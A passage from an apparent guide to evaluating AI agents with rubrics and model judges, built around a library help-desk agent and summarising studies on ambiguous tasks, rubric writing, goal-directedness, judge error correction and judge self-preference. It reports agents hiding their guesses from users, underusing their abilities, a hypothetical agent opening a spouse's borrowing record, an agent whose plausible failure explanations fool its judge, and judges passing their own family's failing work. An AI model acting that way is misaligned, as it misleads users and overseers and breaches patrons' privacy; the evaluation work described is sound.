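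One content-moderation system tests each post against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the post to people when the verdicts differ. Similarly, while drafting its criteria, the library could ask the model for several readings of "privacy" and a conversation whose verdict would depend on the reading. A good example would be a mother asking which of her six-year-old son's picture books are overdue. The staff can then decide whether she may see his record and write the answer into the criterion.

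### Do models notice that something is open?

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for the library not to wait for the model to raise such questions itself. It tested agents that build predictive models from data, a task that differs from writing criteria but also starts from an incomplete description of what somebody wants.

The researchers took tasks with a clear goal and made a second version of each in which part of the goal was unclear. In 51 tasks, they hid what the agent should predict. In one of these, the agent originally had to predict the number of bicycles hired each hour, which was in a column called "count". The researchers renamed the column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2" with the same values in a different order, and asked the agent to predict the "value". In 61 other tasks, they left the data alone and removed the scoring rule from the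 instructions. An agent needs to know the rule because some rules reward accurate probabilities and others reward yes-or-no answers. People and language models checked that each edited task allowed more than one reasonable interpretation.

Five agents, using models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, attempted the tasks. When the target was hidden, the share of runs in which they pursued a wrong one ranged from 39% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 63% (GPT-5.4). With two plausible columns to choose from, random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so these rates don't show that the agents guessed badly. More worryingly, the agents hardly ever told the user they had guessed. At most 4% of any agent's final answers presented the choice as an assumption the user could overrule. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity in its working in 64% of runs, yet none of its final answers invited a correction.

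When the scoring rule was missing, the agents optimised for a different rule in 5% to 18% of runs. In a further 8% to 49%, they did no real modelling and submitted, for example, the same prediction for every case.

Agents did much better when each could ask one short question before it began modelling, which a language model that knew the missing information answered truthfully. The share of runs with a wrong target fell to between 2% and 24%. GPT-5.4's average score had dropped from 0.61 on the original tasks to 0.32 on the ambiguous ones, and it rose to 0.52 when the model could ask a question.

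The agents were much worse at knowing when to ask. When allowed to ask freely, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question on every task, including those that were already clear, and 88% of its questions on the clear prediction tasks were about style. When told to ask only if necessary, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing scoring rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. Under the same instruction, it asked about 94% of the hidden targets and 70% of the missing rules, and it asked nothing when the task was clear.

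Stoisser and colleagues constructed these ambiguities deliberately, so the percentages don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. A librarian may also give a less helpful answer than a model that has the solution in front of it. But the library can let its model ask more questions than an agent could in the middle of a task. Questioning every patron at a help desk would be a nuisance, but the model is drafting only one rubric, so it can ask twenty questions and the staff can ignore fifteen of them. The library should therefore have the model list its questions and assumptions before it writes any criteria.

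### Model-written and expert-written criteria

Models also make unstated assumptions when they write criteria. One instruction in RubricBench, a collection for testing rubrics, is "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate given. The experts' criteria require a response to identify the missing rate and ask for it. The model's criteria check only the arithmetic, so they favour a response that assumes 3% over one that asks for the rate.

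*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of responses for which people had already marked the better one. In many pairs, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer merged the two lists and kept only the criteria that had consensus. Each judge then chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the experts' rubric, while everything else stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the seven judges.

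| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Some judges scored below the 50% that guessing would give, because so many of the pairs are misleading. Each judge chose better with its own rubric, but six of the seven improved by less than seven points. The experts' rubric added another 22 to 28 points.

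Both missing and irrelevant criteria contribute to this gap. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched none of the experts'. For example, when a user asked for a program to translate database queries, one model's rubric required a particular software library that the user had never mentioned. It also left out the main problem, which was that the program could not possibly handle "all the cases", as the user wanted.

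The missing criteria seem to cause much of the error. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with only two of the experts' criteria, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric. Generating more rubrics did not help. On safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 25% to 29% of cases with model-written rubrics and in 89% to 91% with the experts', largely because the models' rubrics had no criterion for when a response should refuse. This matters for a library that wants its agent to protect patrons' records.

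Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh. If only one annotator thought of a sensible criterion, it would have been dropped from the experts' list, and a model that wrote it would get no credit. The pairs are also harder than ordinary ones, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Even so, the gap is similar for weak and strong judges, and a better model alone did not close it.

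Since the library needs only one rubric, a librarian can write her own criteria in an afternoon, before she sees the model's draft, and then compare the two lists. She can also have the judge score the same conversations with both rubrics and check whether the rankings match. *Rubricon* (2026) makes this comparison on four collections with expert rubrics. The conversations whose ranks differ most between the two rubrics are the ones worth reading.

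### Should the criteria change after the first results?

The annotators in RubricBench wrote their criteria without seeing any responses, so that they could not tailor the criteria to the responses. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, argue that nobody can complete a set of criteria without seeing responses.

Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool for evaluating a model that extracted names from tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria, the participants edited them, and they then graded outputs as good or bad. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of mistake they had not foreseen, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had a criterion that the extracted items should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with a single exception. After seeing how much the outputs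 varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. The researchers call such changes criteria drift. They doubt that it would stop if people had more time, because people change their criteria in response to the outputs and new outputs keep arriving.

The study was small, and the researchers supplied the task. People who know their own purpose well may need fewer revisions. But the library's staff would plausibly not think of the greeting about divorce until they had read it in a conversation, and revising the criteria would then correct that omission.

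Revision can also loosen the criteria to match what the agent already does. Suppose the agent reliably sends a ticket when a patron disputes a charge, but rarely when a patron mentions trouble paying. After reading fifty conversations, the staff may decide that "trouble paying" was too broad and delete it. The score goes up, and the patron with the debt-collection letter is no longer a difficult case. Similarly, the participants may have changed "all" proper nouns to "most" because "most" was good enough for the purpose, or because they had got used to what the model produced. One way to tell is to ask whether they would have made the same change if the model had met the original criterion.

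The library can revise its criteria and still fix them before scoring if it treats revision like drafting, and keeps the conversations it reads apart from those it scores:

1. It draws 200 conversations at random and splits them in half.
2. The staff read the first half, revise the rubric as much as they like, and write down a reason for each change.
3. They freeze the rubric and give it a version number.
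4. The judge scores the second half, which nobody involved in the revision has read.
5. If the second half reveals another omission, the staff note it for the next version and leave the score as it is.

The judge can score the first half too, but only for comparison. Suppose each half has 100 conversations, and the agent meets a criterion in 92% of the first half and 80% of the second. The standard error of the difference is about five points, so the twelve-point gap suggests that the rubric fits the first half too closely. A gap of three points would be too small to suggest this.

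However, a second set of conversations does not protect the library from a lower standard. An agent that ignores patrons with money trouble will ignore them in both sets, so deleting the phrase raises both scores. The written reasons are the main defence, because someone who compares them with the statement of purpose can see that "the agent rarely does this" does not justify dropping the requirement.

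The library will have to repeat the exercise from time to time. Shankar and colleagues point out that replacing the model or changing its instructions can produce new kinds of output, and people may then want new criteria.

### Achieving a goal and pursuing it

The criteria so far concern what the agent achieves, but an agent can do its best and still fail, or succeed with little effort. Suppose a patron wants a novel in large print. One agent searches by title, author and series, and finds nothing because the catalogue entry is wrong. Another tries one search and gives up. Both fail the first criterion, but the library should correct its catalogue in the first case and change the agent in the second.

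Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, devised a way to separate ability from what they call goal-directedness, the tendency to use one's abilities and resources for a given goal. They compare an agent's result with the best result that its own abilities would allow:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

Here E[R] is the agent's average result, E[R₀] is the average result of acting at random, and E[R*] is the average result the agent would get if it used its abilities fully. A value of 1 means the agent uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

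E[R*] is difficult to find, so Everitt and colleagues used subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from three to five that were each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement contained a random error of about 10%, so a careful builder would measure every block several times and take the average. In a separate subtask, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues recorded its errors, added errors of the same size to the heights in the tower task, and simulated which two blocks the model would choose. The average height of the simulated towers is E[R*].

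Two randomly chosen blocks make a tower 15 cm tall on average. If a model measures well enough to build a 17 cm tower but builds a 16 cm one (invented figures), its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its measurements allow.

They ran this and three other block-building tasks on eight models in March and April 2025. Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved the results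 somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the findings are weak evidence about current ones. The method also assumes that a model understands how the subtasks fit together and tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one. Everitt and colleagues found from the logs that the models nearly always had the right plan. A model may also have learned in training to keep its work short, in which case it takes few measurements because of a competing goal rather than a lack of effort.

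The library could use the idea without the formula by asking the agent to find 20 large-print editions, one request at a time, and then putting the same requests into longer conversations about fines and opening hours. If the agent finds 19 editions when the requests are made on their own and 11 in the longer conversations, its ability to search the catalogue is not the main problem.

Measuring how fully an agent uses its abilities for a stated goal may not reveal whether it is also pursuing another goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot establish this, because an agent with a different goal may still behave as its developers wish whenever that serves its own goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, move through a grid to a goal square. In one version,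 the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%. In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. Scoring only whether the model reached the goal in the first version would have almost completely hidden its attraction to the key.

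From the model's internal activity, Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the moves the model was about to make. Its actions mostly fitted that map. They studied one model in a very simple world, and a library that rents its agent from a developer may not have access to the agent's internal activity.

The library can still vary the situation, as they did with the key. An agent that sends a ticket whenever a conversation gets long will satisfy the fourth criterion in most difficult cases, because difficult cases tend to run long. In those cases it looks the same as an agent that recognises patrons in trouble. The library can tell the two agents apart by testing both on a long, easy conversation about gardening books and a short one in which a patron mentions that she can't pay.

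## How does a judge score the criteria, and how are the scores combined?

Once the rubric is frozen, the judge can start scoring the conversations. In one, a patron asks for a particular cookbook and disputes a late fee. The agent searches the catalogue and correctly tells her that the central branch has a copy on the shelf. It also opens her husband's borrowing record, perhaps to see whether he already has the book, and then sends the staff a ticket about the fee.

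To score the privacy criterion, the judge searches the agent's calls to the loan system and finds the one that opened the husband's record. It finds no request from him in the earlier messages, so it marks the criterion "not met" and copies the call next to the verdict. A librarian can then check the verdict without rereading the conversation. The agent meets the other three criteria. A judge that saw only the chat would have passed the agent on privacy too, because the agent never told the patron that it had looked at her husband's loans.

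The evidence that a judge receives can therefore decide the verdict. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, chose the evidence separately for each type of criterion. Their benchmark asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, writing the code from scratch. When an agent finishes, the researchers copy its work to a fresh machine and run it, which separates results that the code produces from any that the agent put in the files itself. A language-model judge then sees different files for different questions:

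- To decide whether the code looks correct, it sees the source code.
- To decide whether the code ran, it sees the source code and the log of the run.
- To decide whether the results match the paper's, it sees the log and the output files, but not the source code.

A whole submission is often too long for the model, so the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. It therefore misses any decisive file ranked lower. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, the judge's verdicts reached an F1 score of 0.83 against those of human experts. F1 penalizes both wrong passes and wrong failures. A perfect judge would score 1, and random verdicts scored 0.49.

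### Reading and checking

Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version of the test, in which the judge only reads the code and nobody runs it. Grading with o3-mini then costs about 85% less. But code that looks right can still crash or give the wrong numbers, and for agents built on OpenAI's o1, the scores correlated only weakly with those on the full test (r = 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

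The library similarly has to choose whether its judge only reads the conversation or can also query the ticket database. The judge can use the conversation alone to compare the agent's claim about the cookbook with the catalogue result in the record. It needs the database to tell whether the ticket about the late fee reached the staff, because the ticket system may have returned a confirmation and then lost the ticket.

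Giving the judge more access can also create risks. If it could open loan records, the library would have a second program reading what its patrons borrow, even though the judge needs only a list of the agent's calls to score the privacy criterion. Any access should be read-only, since a judge that could edit tickets might change what it is measuring.

### Binary and graded scales

The verdicts so far are binary, so the ticket that reads "Patron needs help" gets the same mark as a useful one. The library could grade tickets from 0 to 2, or split the criterion into two binary ones, one for whether the agent sent a ticket and one for whether the ticket describes the problem. Starace and colleagues kept splitting their criteria until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes.

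A graded scale records partial success only if the judge and the people who check it agree on what the middle grades mean. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a set of judges called Agent GPA, for "goal, plan, action". Each judge scores one aspect of an agent's work, such as its choice of tools or how closely it followed its plan, from 0 to 3. The instructions define 0 and 3 strictly and 1 and 2 more loosely. On 59 trajectories from an agent that researches questions on the web, the judges' scores were within one point of a person's in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the aspect. Because many disagreements were between 1 and 2, the researchers merged those grades, but agreement still averaged only 73.1%.

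A judge can score consistently and still disagree with a person. Over five repeated runs, the judge of efficiency was the most consistent of the six (0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), but after the merging it agreed with the person on only 36% of trajectories. Jia and colleagues suspect that it was marking agents down for errors unrelated to efficiency. More detailed instructions can make a judge more consistent. When a program rewrote the instructions for judging plans to include finer scoring rules, alpha rose from 0.63 to 0.81, though that doesn't show that the new scores were closer to a person's.

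Binary criteria are the safer start for the library. If the staff want a middle grade for tickets, they should define it as exactly as the other grades, for example "names the problem but not the patron".

### "Not met" and "not shown"

Sometimes the judge finds no sign that the agent met a criterion because the record is incomplete. If the ticket log covers the whole conversation and contains no ticket, the agent did not meet the fourth criterion. If the log was down during the conversation, the agent may have sent an unrecorded ticket, and the right verdict is "not shown". Both verdicts differ from "not applicable", which the library's evidence rules already cover.

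The choice of how to treat missing cases can change the score considerably. Suppose 100 conversations contain a difficult case. The log shows a ticket for 60 of them and no ticket for 20, and the other 20 took place on the afternoon when the log was down. Counting the missing cases as failures gives a rate of 60%, and leaving them out gives 75%. The true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. If the log's failure had nothing to do with the agent, 75% is the best estimate, but the library should publish the number of missing cases beside it.

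Leaving out cases with missing evidence is a mistake when the agent was responsible for supplying it. PaperBench requires an agent to provide a script that runs its experiments, and a submission without one scores 0 on every criterion about running the code or matching the results. If those criteria were left out of the score instead, training an agent on the scores could teach it not to supply evidence.

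One of the agents that Jia and colleagues assessed repairs software without writing out its plans, which it was not asked to supply. Because nobody could observe the plans, they left out the judges that assess plans instead of scoring the plans as 0. The library can make the same distinction by counting a missing ticket against the agent but not a missing log.

### Separate criteria or one overall score?

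All this takes more work than asking for a holistic score, and the strongest evidence in its favour comes from Agent GPA. Experts had marked 281 errors in the 59 research trajectories. The separate judges together found 267 of them (95.0%), while a single judge that looked for every kind of error at once found at most 154 (54.8%). The separate judges also correctly located 85.8% of the errors, compared with 49.1% for the single judge. The gap in detection was widest for minor errors, where the separate judges found 80.7% and the single judge found less than 30%.

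However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the criteria. Using several judges means that each trajectory is read several times, and Jia and colleagues did not test a single judge with the same number of readings. They gave the single judge the same description of the agent, which barely helped it find errors, but they do not report giving it the labelled examples that the separate judges had. Instructions and examples written for the agent made a difference in a later test with stricter marking, where the judge of logical consistency found 83.6% of the relevant errors with them and 57.9% with general instructions.

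Finding more errors also brought more false alarms. Only 37% of the errors reported by the plan judge matched one that the experts had marked, compared with 88% for the tool-call judge. Some of the unmatched reports were real errors that the experts had missed, so the true figures are probably higher. On a second set of 17 trajectories, from a data-analysis agent made by Snowflake, the researchers' company, two of the judges agreed with people's scores 82.3% of the time.

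*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MADE, a system that uses a judge's scores on separate criteria to improve an agent's work. MADE splits a vague instruction into requirements that the judge can mark 0 or 1. A model produces several solutions, the judge scores each by the unweighted average of its marks and explains what is wrong, and the model revises the higher-scoring half. On a set of software projects, the final solutions met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best rival system. On a set of hard instructions, 95% of MADE's responses satisfied every requirement, compared with 72% for a single attempt by the same model.

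These results show that the whole process works, but not that splitting the instruction was the reason, because Zhao and colleagues never ran the same process with a holistic judge. When they removed the judge's written comments in one chart-drawing experiment, the average score fell from 59.85 to 54.30 out of 100, so the comments account for some of the benefit. In the software results, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% to 61.9% over three rounds of revision, but the share of projects that met all their requirements fell from 3.6% to 1.8%. With rates this low, the fall may amount to a single project, but revision clearly did not produce more finished projects.

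A more direct test of whether criteria improve a judge's score had mixed results. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and gave them to eight judges. In one task the judges chose the better of two responses, and in the other they rated single responses from 1 to 5. Each judge answered every checklist item "yes", "no" or "n/a" and then gave an overall verdict.

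They also tried using a checklist only where it seemed necessary. Each judge first scored a response ten times without a checklist, and received one only if those scores varied by more than a set amount. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges chose between two responses, but in no combination when they rated responses from 1 to 5.

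The human ratings may be part of the problem. The three experts who rated single responses did not agree well, with correlations of 0.35 on the easier instructions and 0.52 on the harder ones. Furuhashi and colleagues looked at a sample of checklist items that had lowered a judge's agreement with the experts, and found over 85% of them usable. An item such as "Does the letter have approximately 250 words?" can be a fair requirement even if the experts paid little attention to length when they rated responses from 1 to 5.

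We can't tell from the study how well a sum of separate verdicts would have done, because its judges always gave the final score themselves. The library can expect separate criteria to give it a better idea of what went wrong, but it would have to test on its own conversations whether the total is more accurate than a holistic score.

### Sub-goals in long tasks

An agent that operates a desktop computer may need hundreds of steps for one task, and a verdict on the final result gives little information about where it failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) splits 305 such tasks into 2,814 sub-goals, about nine per task. A language model proposed the sub-goals and people corrected them. The researchers kept only tasks in which an agent has to complete the earlier sub-goals before it can attempt the later ones.

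The judge receives the whole trajectory at once, including the screenshots. For each step, it decides which sub-goal the agent was working on, whether that sub-goal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the sub-goal. A sub-goal counts as complete if any step completed it. This rule would credit an agent for saving a file that it later deleted, so a library using the rule would also have to check that the agent had not cancelled its own ticket.

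In 94.1% of cases, the best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the human annotators on whether the agent had completed a sub-goal. A second person, working independently, agreed with them in 95.6%. But the judge was poor at recognising impossible sub-goals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. Its F1 score on feasibility was 61.9 out of 100, compared with 91.6 for the second person, and it marked 5.1% of cases as infeasible, while the annotators marked 15.3%. Wang and colleagues therefore had people decide which sub-goals were feasible, and counted only those when scoring agents. A library would similarly need people to identify requests for books it doesn't own.

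They combined the verdicts in two ways, which put the agents in different orders:

| Agent | Tasks with every feasible sub-goal complete | Feasible sub-goals complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 finished more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol but completed fewer sub-goals. This can happen if Opus 4.8 tends to get stuck early, since an agent that fails at the second of nine sub-goals usually misses the remaining seven. If all tasks had the same number of sub-goals, Opus 4.8 would have missed about 60% of the sub-goals in the tasks it failed, and Sol about 27%. The judge is a GPT-5.6 model, so some of Sol's lead in the last column could come from the judge favouring a related model.

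Neither column measures wasted effort. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every sub-goal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

### Combining the verdicts

The most common way to combine verdicts is a weighted mean:

S = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

Here vₖ is the verdict on criterion k, usually 0 or 1, and wₖ is its weight. A graded verdict also works if it is first rescaled to a 0–1 range. In the conversation about the cookbook, the agent met every criterion except privacy. With the library's weights of 3, 2, 3 and 2, the score is (3 + 2 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.70. If every criterion had the same weight, the score would be 3/4 = 0.75. The library could also make privacy a condition of passing, so that any conversation that fails it scores 0.

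The judge's verdicts are the same in all three cases, so more evidence about the conversation can't show which score is right. The choice depends on what the library thinks good service can make up for. With the weighted mean, opening the husband's record lowers the score by three points out of ten, and helpful answers can make up most of that loss. If leaving the record closed is a condition of passing, they can't make up any of it. A library that has promised its patrons confidentiality may well prefer the condition, while one that is choosing between two search tools may not.

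Making privacy a condition of passing also has drawbacks. The conversation about the cookbook would score the same as one in which the agent leaked a record, invented a book and ignored a distressed patron, so the score would no longer reflect the agent's improvement in other ways. The judge's mistakes would also change the score more. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of faultless conversations on privacy, the average score for faultless conversations falls from 1 to 0.985 with the weighted mean, but to 0.95 with the condition.

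Requiring the agent to meet every criterion is even stricter. If a judge marks each met criterion as met 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a faultless conversation passes 81% of the time with four criteria and 63% of the time with nine.

Criteria that don't apply drop out of both sums, so an agent can get a lower score for the same mistake because it had an easier conversation. If the patron had not disputed the fee, the fourth criterion would not have applied, and the same breach of privacy would have brought the score down to 5/8 = 0.625. The library should therefore publish the pass rate for each criterion as well as the total. It can also rescore the same verdicts under each rule to see whether its preferred agent still wins.

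### Weights in a tree

When the weights are in a flat list, splitting a criterion can raise its share of the score even if nobody meant to make it more important. Suppose the library replaces its privacy criterion with separate criteria for borrowing records, searches and checking a patron's identity. If each has a weight of 3, privacy's share of the score rises from 30% to 56% (9 points out of 16).

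PaperBench avoids this by arranging its criteria in a tree. The top criterion is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. The level below covers the separate contributions, which divide further into criteria that the judge can pass or fail. Each criterion has a weight relative to the others under the same parent. The judge marks the criteria at the bottom, and then each parent, up to the top, gets the weighted mean of its children's scores.

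A criterion's share of the final score is therefore the product of its shares at each level. In the library's tree, privacy would keep its 30%, and its three new children would get 10% each if they had equal weights. A model could add detail to one part of the rubric without taking weight from the rest.

Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the original paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. They set the weights by hand, based on how important a result is rather than how difficult it is to achieve. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria at the bottom level. An agent can earn a fair amount of credit without reproducing any results, because correct code earns points even if it never runs. Starace and colleagues designed the scoring this way so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved, but a score of 40% therefore does not show that an agent reproduced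 40% of the results.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The calculations so far take the judge's verdicts as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how its mistakes change a pass rate. Let θ be the true share of conversations in which the agent meets a criterion, s the share of met criteria that the judge passes, and f the false-pass rate, which is the share of unmet criteria that it passes. The rate that the library observes will on average be

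p = θs + (1 − θ)f

Suppose θ = 0.60, s = 0.95 and f = 0.10. Then p = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61. The judge wrongly fails 3% of all conversations and wrongly passes 4%, so these errors nearly cancel out.

The judge's errors don't cancel out at other rates. With the same judge, a true rate of 0.20 appears as 0.27 and a true rate of 0.95 appears as 0.91, so bad agents look better than they are and good agents look worse. Differences also shrink to s − f = 0.85 of their real size, so an improvement of 20 points appears as 17.

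If the library knows s and f, it can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (p − f)/(s − f) = (0.61 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.51/0.85 = 0.60

Statisticians have used this correction for medical screening tests since 1978. It adjusts a rate over many conversations but can't identify which verdicts were wrong. If all the criteria apply to every conversation, the library can correct each criterion's rate and then take the weighted mean. A score with a pass condition is harder to correct because it depends on which failures occur together in a conversation.

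To estimate s and f, people must label a sample of conversations that the judge has also scored. They estimate s from the conversations they label as meeting the criterion and f from the rest, so they need plenty of both. In their main simulation, Lee and colleagues used 100 of each, plus 1,000 conversations that only the judge had scored, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. With those sample sizes and the error rates above, their formula would give the library a result of 0.60, plus or minus about 0.06.

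That margin is only slightly better than the margin of about 0.07 the library would get without the judge, by having people label 200 randomly chosen conversations and taking the pass rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven judges, using votes from a public site where people choose between two models' answers. None of the judges was accurate enough for the corrected rate to have less random error than the human labels alone. On an easier set of tasks, even a small model was accurate enough. The judge becomes more useful when the library can reuse the labels each month. The correction allows this even if the true pass rate changes, as long as s and f stay the same.

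Rare failures make the sample harder to collect. If the agent opens a record improperly in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 200 will contain about four breaches, far too few to estimate f. The staff could label extra conversations in which the agent opened any borrowing record, or stage some breaches themselves, though staged breaches may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the estimate of f too low. Labelling only the conversations the judge marked as failures wouldn't work, because the staff would never see the breaches it missed.

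The correction divides by s − f, so when the judge is poor and this difference is close to zero, small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction can also make a comparison between two models worse if it uses the same s and f for both. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same s and f for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

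The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with s − f at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A different method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

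The same thing could happen when the library updates its agent. Suppose the old version truly meets a criterion in 60% of conversations and the new one in 50%, but the new one explains its failures so plausibly that the judge's false-pass rate rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The observed rate for the new version is 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.675. If the library corrects this with the old error rates, it gets 0.68 and concludes that the agent improved by eight points, when it actually got ten points worse.

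The library therefore has to label conversations from both versions before it compares them. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model with confidence intervals, and saying whether the correction used shared or separate labels. If the difference in s − f between the two models is clearly not zero, a shared correction is hard to defend. Even when that difference looks small, a narrow lead can come from the judge's remaining errors. This happened in his mathematics example, where two almost equally accurate models appeared to be 8.9 points apart.

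## Does a judge favour an agent built on the same or a related model?

A judge's false-pass rate can depend on whose agent it is reading. Suppose the library is choosing between two agents. One runs on a model from the judge's own family, and the other on a model from a different developer. Each agent truly meets a criterion in 60% of conversations, and the judge passes 95% of the met criteria for both. But its false-pass rate is 0.20 for its own family and 0.10 for the other. The library then sees these pass rates:

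- Related agent: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65
- Unrelated agent: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61

The related agent looks four points better, although the two are equally good. If θ is the true rate at which both agents meet the criterion, the gap is (1 − θ) times the difference between the false-pass rates, so it shrinks as the agents improve. If θ were 95%, the same judge would score them only half a point apart.

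### Three reasons for a higher score

The library can't tell from the scores alone why the related agent is ahead. It may simply be better. If its true rate were 0.65 and the judge's false-pass rate were 0.10, it would also score 0.65.

The lead may also come from self-preference, or from a mistake that the agent and the judge share, such as treating loan records as public. A shared mistake could produce the lead without any favouritism. Suppose each agent has 100 conversations, of which 40 fail the privacy criterion. The related agent makes the shared mistake in 6 of its 40 failures, and the judge passes all 6, plus 2 of the other 34. The unrelated agent makes it in only 2, and the judge passes both, plus 2 of the other 38. The false-pass rates are again 8/40 = 0.20 and 4/40 = 0.10.

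To separate these explanations, the staff can label conversations from both agents, which shows whether the related agent is really better, and then read the false passes. If most of the false passes involve the same misconception, the staff can give the judge an unrelated agent's conversation containing that mistake. If the judge passes that conversation too, it needs a clearer criterion, such as "loan records are private even from family members". If the judge fails it, the library needs a different judge.

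Shared mistakes are a particular risk when the judge has no answer to check against. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that how well a judge can evaluate answers is limited by how well it can solve the same tasks. A judge running on the agent's own model is therefore likely to misunderstand the tasks the agent fails. A judge from another model family will also misunderstand some tasks, but not all the same ones. The library's evidence rules reduce the problem because a judge that has the catalogue result doesn't have to work out whether a book was on the shelf.

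### Measuring self-preference on tests with known answers

To test whether a judge's high scores for its own work are deserved, researchers need work that can be checked without a judge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used two datasets that a program can check. One has 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as "no commas". The other has 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests in total. Each test became a yes-or-no criterion, and the judge read the code and decided whether it would pass.

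Twelve models from five families produced the outputs, and the same twelve judged them. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues computed an overestimation ratio:

R = (false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs) / (average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and the library's hypothetical judge would have a ratio of 0.20/0.10 = 2 for its family. Because the ratio covers only outputs that really failed, a model doesn't get a higher ratio by writing better code. Dividing by the rate for unrelated models adjusts for judges that are lenient with everyone. The denominator excludes outputs from the judge's relatives, because favouritism towards them would raise it and mask the judge's favouritism towards its own outputs. A second version puts the relatives' outputs in the numerator instead.

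Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1 on code. The table shows seven of the twelve judges. Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that were right, including those on passing code.

| Judge | False passes, own code | False passes, unrelated code | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 91% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 67% |
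| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 95% |
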